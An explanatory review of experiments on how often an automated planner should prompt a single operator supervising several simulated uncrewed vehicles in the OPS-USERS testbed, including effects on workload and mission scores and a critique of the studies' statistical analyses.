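# Replanning frequency and mission performance when one operator supervises several uncrewed vehicles

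## What does replanning mean when one operator supervises several vehicles?

Uncrewed vehicles are aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that carry no pilot or driver. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues note that such a vehicle typically needs several operators, often more than a comparable crewed one, and that the U.S. Department of Defense envisions one person controlling several vehicles at once. Nobody can steer four vehicles by hand, so in such a system software does the steering and most of the scheduling, and the person supervises. The software that assigns tasks to vehicles and proposes schedules is called the automated planner.

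Replanning means revising the vehicles' schedule, which soon goes out of date because the vehicles and their targets move. A new target may appear, a known one may wander off, or headquarters may change its priorities, and the old plan then sends a vehicle to the wrong place. A computer can work out a new schedule in seconds, but the operator has to review it while doing other work. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning can cause high operator workload and, eventually, poorer performance of the whole system. The meanings of "replanning" and "performance" in that finding depend a good deal on the simulator they used.

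### The mission in OPS-USERS

That simulator is OPS-USERS, the Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance ("UxV" covers uncrewed vehicles of any type). Researchers at MIT built it with Aurora Flight Sciences, and people have also used its displays to control small real air and ground vehicles. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how it works.

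The operator watches a map of land and water with moving targets, all hidden at the start. The operator has four vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft and a surface boat, which search for targets, and an armed fixed-wing aircraft. The aims are to find as many targets as possible, keep good position estimates of the hostile and unknown ones, and destroy the hostile ones. In Clare and colleagues' experiment on the planner's objective function, each mission had ten targets, either tanks or boats. Three were friendly, three were hostile and four were unknown, and messages during the mission revealed that two of the unknown ones were hostile. The targets moved at roughly 5% of the armed aircraft's cruising speed, on fixed paths that the operator did not know.

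The OPS-USERS experiments leave out several problems that occur in real operations. The sensors never miss a target in view or raise a false alarm, no enemy can shoot a vehicle down, and the planner does not have to account for uncertainty about a vehicle's health or whether it will complete a task. Vehicle breakdowns, which would be an obvious reason to replan in the field, play no part, so plans go out of date mainly because of what happens to the targets and what the operator learns or is told.

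Only the operator can classify and prioritize targets and approve weapons fire. When a vehicle detects something, the operator looks at the sensor image, labels the target hostile, unknown or friendly, and gives it a high, medium or low priority. The operator also answers messages in a chat window, where a simulated command center sends intelligence, changes of priority, permission to fire and requests for status reports. Refueling is entirely automatic, with the planner scheduling each vehicle's return to base as a hard constraint.

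Searching is shared work, and the reason lies in the mathematics of the search. The software divides the map into cells and keeps, for each cell, a probability *p* that it holds at least one undiscovered target. When a vehicle observes a fraction *f* of the cell, the update is

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) × (1 − *f*(*t*)).

A full view of a cell reduces the probability that it contains a target to zero, and a half view halves it. Because the targets move, some probability also flows between neighboring cells at every time step, so ground that a vehicle has already searched slowly becomes worth searching again. The chance that a target passes from one cell to the next is *v* d*t* / (*n e*), where *v* is the expected target speed, d*t* the time between updates, *n* the number of unobstructed neighboring cells and *e* the length of the cell's edge.

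Each vehicle picks the path with the highest cumulative chance of revealing a target, but the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, and in Cummings and colleagues' experiment the software planned only four waypoints ahead. A vehicle may keep searching nearby and never reach a promising area on the far side of the map. The operator can correct this by right-clicking the neglected area to create a search task with a priority and a time window. The planner must then fit this task into the plan.

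### Who decides what

The division of labor depends on two kinds of plan. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) defines the strategic-level plan as the list of tasks that the operator has approved for the team. These tasks might include searching a quadrant, revisiting a boat or destroying a tank. The tactical-level plan specifies which vehicle does each task and when.

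The operator controls only the list. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, stresses that the operator cannot send an order to a single vehicle, take manual control or switch the system to fully automatic. The planner cannot change the strategic-level plan without the operator's approval. By contrast, many earlier systems for supervising several vehicles let the operator directly control an individual vehicle or change how automated the system was.

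At the tactical level, the vehicles divide tasks among themselves by auction. Each vehicle runs its own copy of the planning software and bids on tasks, and its bid for a task is the amount the task would add to its own plan's score. Neighboring vehicles then exchange bids, and each contested task goes to the highest bidder. Bidding and exchange alternate until no task has two owners. This method, called the "consensus-based bundle algorithm", is guaranteed to reach that point as long as the communication network stays connected. Each vehicle ends up with a sequence of several tasks rather than just its next one. For four vehicles and ten tasks, the procedure takes less than a second.

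A separate computer at the ground station, the central mission manager, runs a centralized version of the same task planner. It helps the operator by checking whether the team could carry out a given set of tasks before anyone commits to it.

### One replan, step by step

A replan starts with the planner scoring schedules using an objective function, a formula that the designers fixed in advance. In the original version, the formula rewards the number of tasks assigned, with more weight on high-priority tasks, and penalizes the time lost in switching between vehicles. The system prompts the operator when a new schedule scores higher than the current one by a set threshold. Cummings and colleagues set the threshold at a predicted gain of 10%, while Clare and colleagues set it at 5% in the objective-function experiment. The planner compares schedules only by this formula, so it can't account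 for anything else the operator may care about.

When the system prompts the operator, the replan button on the map turns green and flashes, and an audible alert plays. The operator can respond at once, finish something else first or ignore the prompt. The operator can also press the button without a prompt.

Pressing it opens the Schedule Comparison Tool, which shows three shapes side by side. The gray shape represents the current schedule, the green one the planner's proposal, and the blue one, in the middle, a working schedule that the operator can edit. The upper half of each shape is a grid showing how much of the area the vehicles would search. Below it, a ladder shows what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule includes. The designers wanted operators to compare plans by eye instead of by reading numbers, so the shape with the most color represents the best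 plan.

At first the working schedule is identical to the proposal. If it leaves out a task the operator cares about, the operator drags that task into a triangle marked "assign". This is a "what if" query: the planner tries to build a schedule that includes the task, and the blue shape changes to show the consequences. If no such schedule exists, because there is too little time or fuel or because higher-priority tasks take precedence, the task pops back out of the triangle. The operator can repeat this any number of times. The replan ends when the operator accepts the proposal or the edited version, or cancels and keeps the current schedule.

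Clare and colleagues define replanning as choosing to compare the suggested strategic-level plan with the current one, whether or not the operator accepts the new plan. This definition is convenient because button clicks are easy to log, but it groups together two different events. An operator who opens the tool, looks and cancels has used attention without changing anything for the vehicles, while one who accepts may also have redirected the whole team. If frequent replanning does harm, the cause could be the attention it takes or the changes to the plan, and a count of replans is not enough to determine which.

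In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, opening the Schedule Comparison Tool replaced the map, so the operator could not see the vehicles or targets on the map during a comparison. The experiment used a single display, on the assumption that the operator would be on the move with only a laptop. A ground station with room for two screens can show the tool and the map separately.

### What the vehicles do in the meantime

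While a prompt is unanswered, the vehicles keep carrying out the last strategic-level plan that the operator approved, even if they lose the radio link to the ground station. When the operator accepts a new plan, the vehicles receive only a prioritized list of tasks. They divide the tasks among themselves and can reassign them later. For example, if the boat has a task to revisit a target near the shore and the rotary-wing aircraft finishes its own work early nearby, the two can swap tasks through the auction without waiting for anyone on the ground.

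A vehicle with time to spare before its next task either circles near its last task or searches for new targets, depending on a setting that the operator chooses before the mission. So even if the operator never replans, the team keeps searching, works through the approved tasks and returns for fuel when it has to.

The tactical planner cannot take on a task outside the approved list. Cummings and colleagues suggest that long gaps between replans may delay tasks such as tracking or destroying a target, because the tactical planner does not receive them until the next replan. In the meantime, the vehicles search. Waiting therefore affects some parts of the mission more than others. A late replan may do almost no harm to the search, while a hostile target that has already been found keeps moving. This is the start of the problem of rigidity, which means keeping a plan after new information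 has made a different one better.

### Three different rates

"How often does the system replan?" can mean three things in OPS-USERS, and they can differ by a factor of ten or more.

The planner computes far more often than a person could follow. The planning loop on board the vehicles runs once a second. At the operator's level, the software can typically produce a new, theoretically better plan about every 10 seconds.

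How often the system prompts the operator is a design choice. In the fixed-interval experiment that Cummings and colleagues describe, the researchers set the prompt interval at 30, 45 or 120 seconds, give or take about five, and the system held back any improved plan that arrived too early. Over a ten-minute session, that makes about 20 prompts at the shortest interval, 13 at the middle one and 5 at the longest, out of perhaps 60 improved plans that the planner could have offered. (Some papers report prompt rates instead of intervals, and a shorter interval means a higher rate.) The researchers imposed this regularity for experimental control and say that a planner in actual use would probably not deliver plans so evenly. The later objective-function experiment had no set interval, and the system prompted the operator whenever a plan crossed the 5% threshold.

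Operators may not replan as often as the system prompts them to. In the fixed-interval experiment, only 9 of the 31 participants reviewed plans at the prompted intervals. The rest ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. Researchers who compare prompt intervals therefore control how often a light comes on, but they only observe how often people replan, and people who replan a lot may differ in other ways from people who do not. The difference between the prompted and actual rates matters even more when operators can set the prompt interval themselves with a dial, as they could in a follow-up experiment.

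### Measuring the operator's workload

The experiments measure workload mainly by utilization, the share of mission time in which the operator is busy:

utilization = busy time / total mission time.

For calculating utilization, an operator counts as busy when creating a search task, identifying and labeling a target, approving a weapon launch, using the chat window or replanning in the Schedule Comparison Tool. Watching the map does not count, even when the operator is closely following four vehicles, so utilization is a conservative figure. Cummings and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance could drop significantly once utilization exceeded 70%.

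Replanning counts as busy time, so more replanning raises utilization unless the operator does less of something else. If each replan took 10 seconds (an illustrative figure), an operator who replanned every 30 seconds would spend a third of the mission in the Schedule Comparison Tool, and one who replanned every 120 seconds would spend a twelfth. For this reason alone, a rise in utilization at short prompt intervals would be unsurprising, and it would not by itself show that the extra work hurts the mission.

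An average over a whole mission can also hide changes in workload. Clare reanalyzed data from 30 participants, who each flew two 20-minute missions, and found that utilization generally declined from about 60% at the start to about 30% by the end. An operator may be very busy in the opening minutes, when targets keep appearing, and close to bored ten minutes later.

### Why there is no single mission score

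For the mission itself, the researchers record four measures:

- the percentage of the area that the vehicles covered;
- the percentage of the targets that they found;
- the percentage of time for which they tracked the targets;
- the number (or percentage) of hostile targets destroyed.

Vehicles track a target intermittently. They look at it, leave to do other things and return at a time the planner calculates from how fast the uncertainty about the target's position is growing. In the tracking measure, a target counts as tracked as long as the system has not lost it. If the uncertainty grows too large, the target goes back among those to search for.

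These measures overlap and also compete. A vehicle cannot track a target until the team finds it, or destroy it until the operator labels it hostile, so a poor search lowers performance on the other measures too. But a vehicle that goes back to check on a known target is not covering new ground. The two search measures can also differ, because a team may search a large area that contains few targets. Cummings and colleagues therefore treat area covered as an incomplete measure and use targets found to indicate the quality of the search. The prompt interval can also affect some measures more than others. In the experiment with the adjustable dial, Clare and colleagues found that the starting interval made a significant difference to three of the measures but no significant difference to area covered.

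Combining four numbers into one score requires choosing a weight for each, and that choice can change which of two missions ranks higher. In an invented example, mission A covers 70% of the area and finds 70% of the targets, while mission B covers 60% and finds 90%. With equal weights, B scores higher, 75 to 70. If area counts three times as much as targets, A scores higher, 70 to 67.5. A commander who must declare a coastline clear has reason to give area the extra weight, while one hunting a known group of boats has reason to prefer equal weights.

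The appropriate weights may also change during a mission. In half of the missions in the objective-function experiment, Clare and colleagues changed the operator's orders every five minutes. The first orders were to cover as much area as possible, treat tracking as a low priority and destroy no targets. The next were to search two particular quadrants, still without destroying targets, then to track every target closely, and in the last five minutes to destroy all hostile targets. Destroying a hostile target therefore breached orders in minute 4 but fulfilled them in minute 17, so no fixed weight on "hostile targets destroyed" could be right for the whole mission.

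The planner gives each plan a single score under its own formula, and the operator can watch that score on a small graph in the corner of the map. The score changes when the planner finds a schedule with more tasks, whether or not the current orders call for those tasks.

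## Do operators score worse when the planner prompts them more often?

In the fixed-interval experiment, operators were busier and missions went worse when prompts came more often. Clare and colleagues describe both effects as significant. However, the experimenters controlled only the timing of the prompts, so operators could replan whenever they wished, and many kept to their own timing.

Cummings, Clare and Hart reported the experiment twice in 2010, in the conference paper *Assessing Operator Workload and Performance in Expeditionary Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* and in the *Human Factors* article on human-automation consensus. Clare and colleagues cite the conference paper for the study of prompt rates, and the article for the comparison between operators who followed the prompts and those who did not.

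### The set-up

Hart (2010), the third co-author, reports in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* that 33 people each flew three ten-minute missions, with prompts every 30 seconds in one, every 45 in another and every 120 in the third. Cummings, How and colleagues report 31 participants, perhaps because two people's data were excluded from the analysis. The researchers balanced the order of the intervals across participants so that practice would not favor whichever interval came last.

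The best feature of this design is that every operator flew at all three intervals. People differ in how fast they work a display and how well they divide their attention. If one group had flown only at 30 seconds and another only at 120, a few quick operators in the second group could have produced the whole difference. Here a quick operator counts equally toward every interval.

The mission was fast-paced. Ten targets were hidden on a map that a vehicle could cross in a couple of minutes, and the researchers aimed for a utilization of about 70%, the level above which performance tends to drop. At that level, an operator was busy for seven of the ten minutes and had three left to watch the map. Hart calls this a moderate workload, but it left little time for extra reviewing, so the result may not hold for a slower mission.

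The participants were also fairly new to the system. When Hart later recruited newcomers for another experiment, she gave them training equivalent to what participants in this one had received. It consisted of the same self-paced tutorial and a mock version of the experiment, and took about an hour and a half in all. The fixed-interval results therefore probably describe people in their first hours with OPS-USERS. Someone with months of practice might review a plan faster or immediately recognize which prompts to ignore.

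Each prompt appeared when the planner had found a schedule it rated as clearly better than the current one. If reviewing plans took no time or effort, and the planner's formula matched the aims of the mission, prompting the operator sooner would be unlikely to do harm. The experiment therefore measured the net effect of the benefit from fresher plans and any harm from the extra prompts.

### Busier operators and worse missions

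Clare and colleagues report that higher prompt rates degraded both human and system performance, and that a shorter fixed interval caused higher workload. Maere, Clare and Cummings summarize the earlier result the same way in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. The journal article treats the higher workload as the cause of the poorer performance, but both could have changed with the interval without one causing the other.

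None of these accounts gives the mean scores, mean utilization or test statistics for the 2010 experiment, so they establish the direction of the effect but not its size. A loss of two targets in a hundred and a loss of twenty could both be statistically significant, but the difference would matter a great deal to a commander.

The shape of the effect is also missing. With three intervals, a significant result means that performance in at least one differs from the others. Performance might have improved steadily from 30 seconds to 45 to 120, or it might have been poor at 30 and about equal at the other two. A designer would want long intervals in the first case but would only need to avoid very short ones in the second.

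The same accounts report only overall "system performance", without separate results for area covered, targets found, time tracked and hostile targets destroyed, so it is unclear which of these changed with the interval and which, if any, stayed the same. It would be risky to assume that area covered was the exception, as it was in the later dial experiment, because operators in that experiment could change the interval as they went.

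It is also somewhat unclear what caused the effect. Clare and colleagues attribute it to the rate of prompting, which the experimenters set. In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) attributes it to "the rate of replanning by the human operator", which the experimenters did not set. The balanced design supports only the first claim.

The rate of replanning can change much less than the rate of prompting. In an invented example, 9 of 31 operators follow the prompts at the 30-second interval, but get impatient at the 120-second interval and replan every 60 seconds. The other 22 replan every 45 seconds at both intervals. Over ten minutes, each operator in the first group makes 20 replans at the short interval and 10 at the long one, while each operator in the second group makes about 13 at both. Lengthening the interval therefore cuts the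 number of prompts by 75%, from 20 to 5, but cuts the average number of replans by only about 19%, from about 15 to about 12.

If the real figures were close to these, the significant effect of prompt interval is a little surprising. The operators who followed the prompts may have changed so much that they alone moved the average. Prompts may also burden operators who ignore them. Clare and colleagues point out that operators have to concentrate on the main task while staying ready for alerts, and that dividing attention in this way adds to their mental load. An operator who hears the alert, looks at the flashing button and decides to leave it has still looked away from the vehicles. Utilization does not include such glances, so the measured rise in workload at short intervals could understate the real one.

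### People who followed the prompts and people who did not

The researchers grouped operators by how closely their replans matched the prompts. They called those who matched "consenters", which Hart defines as participants who consistently responded to the planner's prompts. Nine of the 31 participants were consenters. Clare and colleagues report that at least a third of operators ignored the preset intervals, which would be 11 or more people. That leaves at most 11 who followed the prompts some of the time.

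Consenters performed significantly better and had significantly lower workload than the operators who ignored the prompts. The accounts don't give group means for this comparison either. With only nine people in the group, two or three unusually good operators could noticeably shift its average. Participants also weren't assigned to be consenters, so existing differences between operators could explain the result, a problem that the balanced design helps prevent in the comparison of intervals.

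In the conclusion of their journal article, Cummings and colleagues warn about operators who ignore the planner's requests and also "impose rapid replans". These operators open the Schedule Comparison Tool often, so they aren't leaving the vehicles on an old plan, but they choose when to open it. Cummings and colleagues conclude that this adds to the operators' workload and keeps the vehicle network from working at its full capacity.

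Consenters, the operators who followed the planner's prompts, did better overall than those who did not, even though following every prompt at the 30-second interval meant about 20 replans in ten minutes. This result and the finding that frequent replanning harms performance can both be true if many of the other operators replanned even more often, or at worse moments. The published summaries do not include how often each group replanned at each interval, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the number of replans and how much from their timing.

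When operators replanned without a prompt, the planner probably did sometimes have a better plan to offer. The system held back early improvements, so an operator who opened the tool between prompts may well have found a new proposal waiting. The timing could still have been bad for other reasons, such as when an operator stopped partway through identifying a target to check the schedule and was left with two unfinished tasks.

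Consent in this experiment means agreement about when to look at a plan, whether or not the operator accepts it. A participant who opened the tool at every prompt and rejected every proposal would follow the timing perfectly. Clare's thesis describes consenters as operators "with the ability to collaborate effectively" with the planner, which goes further than the definition does, since following the prompts could reflect skill, habit or just having less to worry about at that moment.

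Hart reports that even the consenters, the most compliant participants, could not keep to the prompted rate at the 120-second interval and replanned more often. Clare and colleagues suggest boredom as a possible reason. The 120-second missions therefore do not show what happens when operators replan every two minutes.

Hart based a second experiment on this observation. Its missions lasted four hours, the vehicles moved at a tenth of the speed, and each participant had one fixed prompt interval instead of three.

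| | Fixed-interval experiment | Hart's low-workload experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Mission length | 10 minutes | 4 hours |
| Targets | 10 | 4 |
| Prompt intervals | 30, 45 or 120 seconds | 10, 20 or 30 minutes |
| Intended utilization | about 70% | 15%, 10% or 5%, depending on the interval |
| Intervals per participant | all three | one |

Thirty-nine people took part, three at a time in the same room, and 30 of them produced complete data. People in all the groups found things to do and drifted toward a similar level of total utilization, well above what the mission required, although Hart had expected operators with more frequent prompts to be busier. When prompts are 10 minutes apart or more, the interval seems to have little influence on how busy an operator is. The effect in the ten-minute missions may occur only when prompts arrive about as fast as a person can deal with them. The comparison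 is loose because Hart changed the pace, the length and the number of targets along with the interval.

### Frustration with the planner

After each mission in the fixed-interval experiment, participants filled in a survey. About 35% (11 or 12 people) were frustrated by the automated planner. Clare reports that participants did not always understand what it was doing. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Another described a conflict between what they wanted the aircraft to do and what the algorithm decided.

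These complaints are more about the content of the plans than about how often they arrived. An operator who thinks the proposed plans are wrong has a fair reason to stop answering the prompts and to open the tool at other times to correct them. None of the accounts shows whether the third who ignored the intervals were the same people as the 35% who were frustrated, and the similar size of the two groups is not evidence that they were. The frustration might equally have come from participants who followed every prompt and disliked the plans they saw.

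Clare designed the objective-function experiment in response to a few participants who asked for a way to change how the planner worked. Some operators could choose a single goal for the planner to favor, or any combination of equally weighted goals, while others had the original fixed formula. Operators rated their own performance and confidence highest when they could combine several goals, but their actual performance and workload did not differ significantly from those of operators with the fixed formula. Choosing a single goal helped with individual aims such as finding new targets, but it also led to some breaches of orders, including destroying a target without permission.

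Clare also describes an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six participants planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft in advance. Participants gave their highest rating to the display that gave them the most control over the planner's formula. Judged by mission time and target value alone, the best plans came from a display without that control. In interviews afterward, participants said they had also weighed other things, such as risk.

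A frustrated operator in OPS-USERS whose priorities differ from the planner's may override it for good reasons and still score lower, because the score doesn't measure what that operator was trying to achieve. This could explain part of the gap between consenters and the rest. Caution with the vehicles would not be a good reason to override the planner, though, since nothing in the simulator can shoot them down.

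### Video games and attitudes to uncrewed aircraft

Cummings and colleagues found two participant characteristics associated with performance. Participants with video-game experience tended to collaborate more with the planner and performed better. Those with negative attitudes toward uncrewed aircraft in general tended to perform worse. The researchers discuss the implications for choosing and training future operators.

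The gaming result has at least two possible explanations. People who play a lot of games may trust software more and so follow its prompts, which is roughly the article's view. Or they may just be faster with a mouse and a crowded display, so they finish their other tasks sooner and have time to answer the prompts. If so, answering the prompts would be a sign of spare time and might not be what improved their scores. Testing operators' basic speed with the display before the missions would help distinguish between the two.

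In Hart's later four-hour missions on the same simulator, people who gamed more than once a week did worse at destroying hostile targets. This makes it hard to recommend gamers as operators for every kind of mission. Perhaps habits that help in a busy ten-minute mission are poorly suited to a long, quiet one, but the result doesn't prove that boredom was the reason.

In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Clare found that frequent players of computer and video games were more likely to trust the automation too much. Gamers he primed before the mission to start with lower trust had 10% better system performance than gamers he primed to start with higher trust. Being willing to go along with the planner may therefore improve performance up to a point and then worsen it, since part of the operator's job is to notice what the planner's formula has missed. The gamers in the fixed-interval experiment may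 not have reached that point.

The finding on attitudes is harder to use because the abstract does not say when participants gave their opinions. If they gave them before the first mission, negative attitudes could have contributed to the poor performance, for instance if people who dislike uncrewed aircraft distrust the planner and resist its plans. But if they gave them after the last mission, the attitudes could be a result of performing poorly, since ten minutes of losing targets while a button flashes would lower most people's opinion of the technology. Even attitudes recorded beforehand might reflect something else that affects performance, such as less experience with computers. Rejecting potential operators because of their opinions would require firmer evidence than an association among about thirty participants.

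## What happens when operators set the prompt interval themselves?

Because at least a third of operators had ignored the fixed prompts, Clare and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment in which operators could choose the prompt interval with a dial added to the map display. Operators could set the dial anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds, change it at any time, or select "manual replan" to turn the prompts off. The upper limit is three times the longest interval in the fixed-interval experiment. Settings below about 10 seconds probably made little difference, since the planner takes roughly that long to find a better plan.

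The dial changes only how often the system prompts the operator, not how independent the vehicles are. In "adjustable autonomy", by contrast, the operator changes how much the automation does by itself, and in "adaptive automation", the computer makes that change.

Twenty-nine people aged 18 to 31 took part, about a third of them with some military experience. Each flew three 15-minute missions, with the dial starting at 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third, in a balanced and randomized order. Sixteen had used the simulator without the dial in an OPS-USERS experiment at least a month earlier, and the other 13 practiced on that version for 30 minutes just beforehand.

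Every participant could adjust the prompt interval with the dial, so the experiment compares three starting settings and can't show directly whether having a dial is better than not having one. The fixed-interval experiment offers only a rough comparison, because its missions were five minutes shorter and its participants had less experience with the simulator.

### How operators used the dial

Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, or 62%. Two operators never used it, and nine used it in only one mission. The published counts imply that nine others used it in two missions and nine in all three. In missions where operators used the dial, they changed it 2.4 times on average.

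Operators used the dial most often when it started at 120 seconds, in 21 missions out of 29, compared with 17 at the 30-second start and 16 at the 45-second start. A gap of four or five missions could easily be due to chance. The nine people who used the dial in only one mission provide stronger evidence, because seven of them used it in the mission that started at 120 seconds. If each had picked a mission at random, seven or more would have picked that one less than 1% of the time. This fits Hart's observation that even the most compliant operators in the fixed-interval experiment could not wait the full 120 seconds.

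Few operators wanted to do without prompts. They turned them off at some point in 10 missions, but had turned them back on by the end of six of those. One person finished all three missions with the prompts off.

To summarize each mission in one number, Clare and colleagues calculated a time-weighted average of the prompt interval:

average interval = Σ (*p*ᵢ × *t*ᵢ) / *T*,

where *p*ᵢ is an interval the operator set, *t*ᵢ the time it was in effect and *T* the length of the mission. Suppose an operator leaves the dial at 30 seconds for 5 minutes and then sets it to 90 seconds for the remaining 10. The average is (30 × 5 + 90 × 10) / 15 = 70 seconds. This isn't quite the average gap between prompts. That operator could receive 10 prompts in the first 5 minutes and six or seven in the next 10, which works out to one about every 54 seconds.

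| Starting interval | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions in which operators used the dial | 17 of 29 | 16 of 29 | 21 of 29 |
| Time-weighted average interval, mean | 65 s | 70 s | 102 s |
| Time-weighted average interval, median | 30 s | 45 s | 93 s |
| Interval at the end of the mission, mean | 71 s | 81 s | 94 s |
| Interval at the end of the mission, median | 30 s | 45 s | 68.5 s |

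The time-weighted figures exclude the 10 missions in which the operator turned the prompts off, and the final figures exclude the 4 that ended with them off.

### Did the starting interval influence what operators chose?

The time-weighted average interval differed significantly between the three starting intervals (p < 0.001). The interval at the end of the mission also differed, though less clearly (p = 0.041). Clare and colleagues call this a "framing" effect, meaning that the starting value led operators to choose intervals close to it.

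But many operators didn't choose an interval. In 33 of the 77 missions behind the time-weighted result, the operator never moved the dial, so the average was equal to the starting interval. When operators did move the dial, the average also included the minutes before they moved it, which brought it closer to the starting interval. In the example above, an operator who prefers 90 seconds gets an average of 70.

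The interval at the end of the mission avoids this second problem, and excluding the operators who never moved the dial removes most of the first. Of the missions that started at 30 seconds, 27 ended with the prompts on. Their final intervals averaged 71.48 seconds, for a total of about 1,930 seconds. Twelve of those operators had never moved the dial, so they account for 12 × 30 = 360 seconds. The other 15 share the remaining 1,570 seconds, for a mean of about 105. The same calculation gives a mean of about 112 seconds for the 45-second start and about 83 seconds for the 120-second start.

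So among the operators who used the dial, the mean final setting was no shorter after a short start than after a long one. These means are imprecise, since each comes from only 15 to 20 missions and a single setting of 360 seconds would raise one by nearly 20 seconds. The three means also come from partly different groups of operators. Still, the means suggest that the framing effect came mainly from operators who didn't use the dial. Some of them may have been content with the setting, and others too busy to think about it. Any who ignored the prompts had little reason to adjust them.

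This could also explain an apparent disagreement with an earlier account. Maere and colleagues presented what appears to be the same experiment at a conference in August 2010, and reported in their abstract that operators favored particular replan intervals no matter which interval they started at. That seems to contradict a framing effect, but both descriptions can be true if operators who used the dial moved toward their own preferred intervals while the rest stayed where they started. The abstract may instead refer to how often operators actually replanned, which the starting interval affected much less.

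### How often operators actually replanned

The mean time between actual replans did not differ significantly across the three starting prompt intervals (p = 0.466). On average, people who started at 30 seconds did not open the Schedule Comparison Tool detectably more often than people who started at 120 seconds.

The variation among operators differed with the starting interval. The standard deviation of the mean replan interval was 6.5 seconds at the 30-second start, 9.5 at the 45-second start and 13.0 at the 120-second start, a significant difference (p < 0.001). Clare and colleagues conclude that a short starting interval led operators to replan rapidly and at similar rates, while a long one allowed anything from rapid to infrequent replanning. The evidence that a short start made operators replan at similar rates is stronger than the evidence that it made them replan rapidly, because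 the average replan intervals did not differ significantly.

The intervals operators set correlated only modestly with the intervals at which they replanned (0.325, where 1 would be perfect agreement), although the researchers say the two "aligned closely". Ranking missions by prompt interval accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in their ranking by actual replan interval. The time-weighted prompt intervals had standard deviations of 56 to 68 seconds, compared with 13 seconds or less for the replan intervals. An operator who raised the prompt interval from 30 seconds to three minutes probably didn't slow their replanning by nearly that much.

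Clare and colleagues also suggest that people who can set their own interval are more likely to follow the prompts. This is plausible, since a prompt that arrives when the operator wants one is easier to accept. To test it, the researchers would have needed people flying the same missions without being able to change the interval.

### Different scores from the same amount of replanning

Three of the four mission measures differed significantly with the starting interval (p < 0.001 for each). Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the dial started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds. Area covered did not differ significantly (p = 0.214).

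Clare and colleagues say that these results support the fixed-interval finding and that the 45-second start gave the best performance overall. But in their summary, the 45-second and 120-second starts share the better results for targets found and time tracked, and the 45-second start stands out only for hostile targets destroyed. They report one overall test for each measure and no follow-up tests between pairs of intervals, so the evidence that 45 seconds beats 120 is weaker than the p-values suggest.

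Workload does not obviously explain the differences. Utilization did not differ significantly across the three starting intervals (p = 0.318), which makes overload a less plausible explanation for the low scores at the 30-second start. Operators also gave nearly identical ratings at the three starts, averaging 2.83, 2.69 and 2.76 for workload and 3.00, 3.00 and 2.97 for confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Clare and colleagues take this as a sign that operators used the dial to keep their workload steady. It is equally possible that the starting interval had little effect on workload, since operators replanned about as often at all three.

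Scores differed with the starting interval, but how often operators replanned and how busy they were did not detectably differ. The prompt interval operators actually had also did not correlate significantly with any of the mission measures. It is therefore unclear why the scores differed.

The size of the differences makes this stranger. Dividing each measure's test statistic by the number of missions minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks associated with the starting interval. This share is about 21% for targets found and time tracked, 31% for hostile targets destroyed, and 20% for the time-weighted prompt interval. The starting interval was therefore about as closely related to the number of targets found as to the prompt interval. Prompts are the obvious way it could affect the search, but if the effect worked through the average prompt interval, the relationship with targets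 found should be weaker than the one with the prompt interval, because many other things also affect how many targets a team finds.

With 77 missions, a correlation between prompt interval and score must reach about 0.22 to be significant, so a weaker one may have gone undetected. But a weak correlation would not produce differences this large.

The timing of the prompts might matter more than their average rate. Suppose two operators each replan 20 times in a mission, one at even intervals and the other with 10 of the replans in the first three minutes, when the vehicles are finding their first targets. Their mean replan intervals are roughly the same, but the second operator has much less attention to spare early in the mission. Targets found late also leave less time for tracking, so an early setback could lower more than one measure. All operators began with the starting interval, including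 those who later changed it. Comparing replans and targets found minute by minute would show whether the 30-second missions fell behind early.

In the data, operators who set longer intervals didn't score better. This is evidence against another possible explanation for lower scores with the same number of replans, which is that unanswered prompts distracted operators. Utilization doesn't include that distraction, but longer intervals should have reduced it and raised scores.

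### Treating 87 missions as independent

Clare and colleagues compared the starting intervals with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group has higher ranks than another. The test doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve, but it assumes they are independent. Here 29 people flew the 87 missions, three each, and a quick operator is likely to do well in all three.

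In an invented example, two operators each complete three missions with different starting prompt intervals. The quicker operator finds 80% of the targets when the interval starts at 30 seconds and 90% in each of the other two missions. The slower operator finds 50% in the 30-second mission and 60% in each of the others. Both lose 10 points in the 30-second mission, but ranking all six missions together hides much of that loss because the operators differ by 30 points. A Friedman test ranks each operator's three missions separately, so it would put the 30-second mission last for both.

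In comparisons between starting intervals, the mistake probably makes real differences harder to detect. It is therefore unlikely to have produced the significant differences in targets found, time tracked and hostile targets destroyed, and a matched test might well have given stronger evidence for them. The non-significant results are less certain. A matched test might have found that people replanned more often, or were busier, at the 30-second start, which would resolve part of the puzzle.

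The problem has the opposite effect on relationships that depend on stable differences between people. If some people habitually set long intervals and also replan slowly, each contributes up to three similar points to the correlation between the two, and the analysis counts these as separate evidence. The correlation of 0.325 has a p-value of 0.004 if all 77 missions are treated as independent, but about 0.09 if only the 29 people are. The appropriate value is probably in between.

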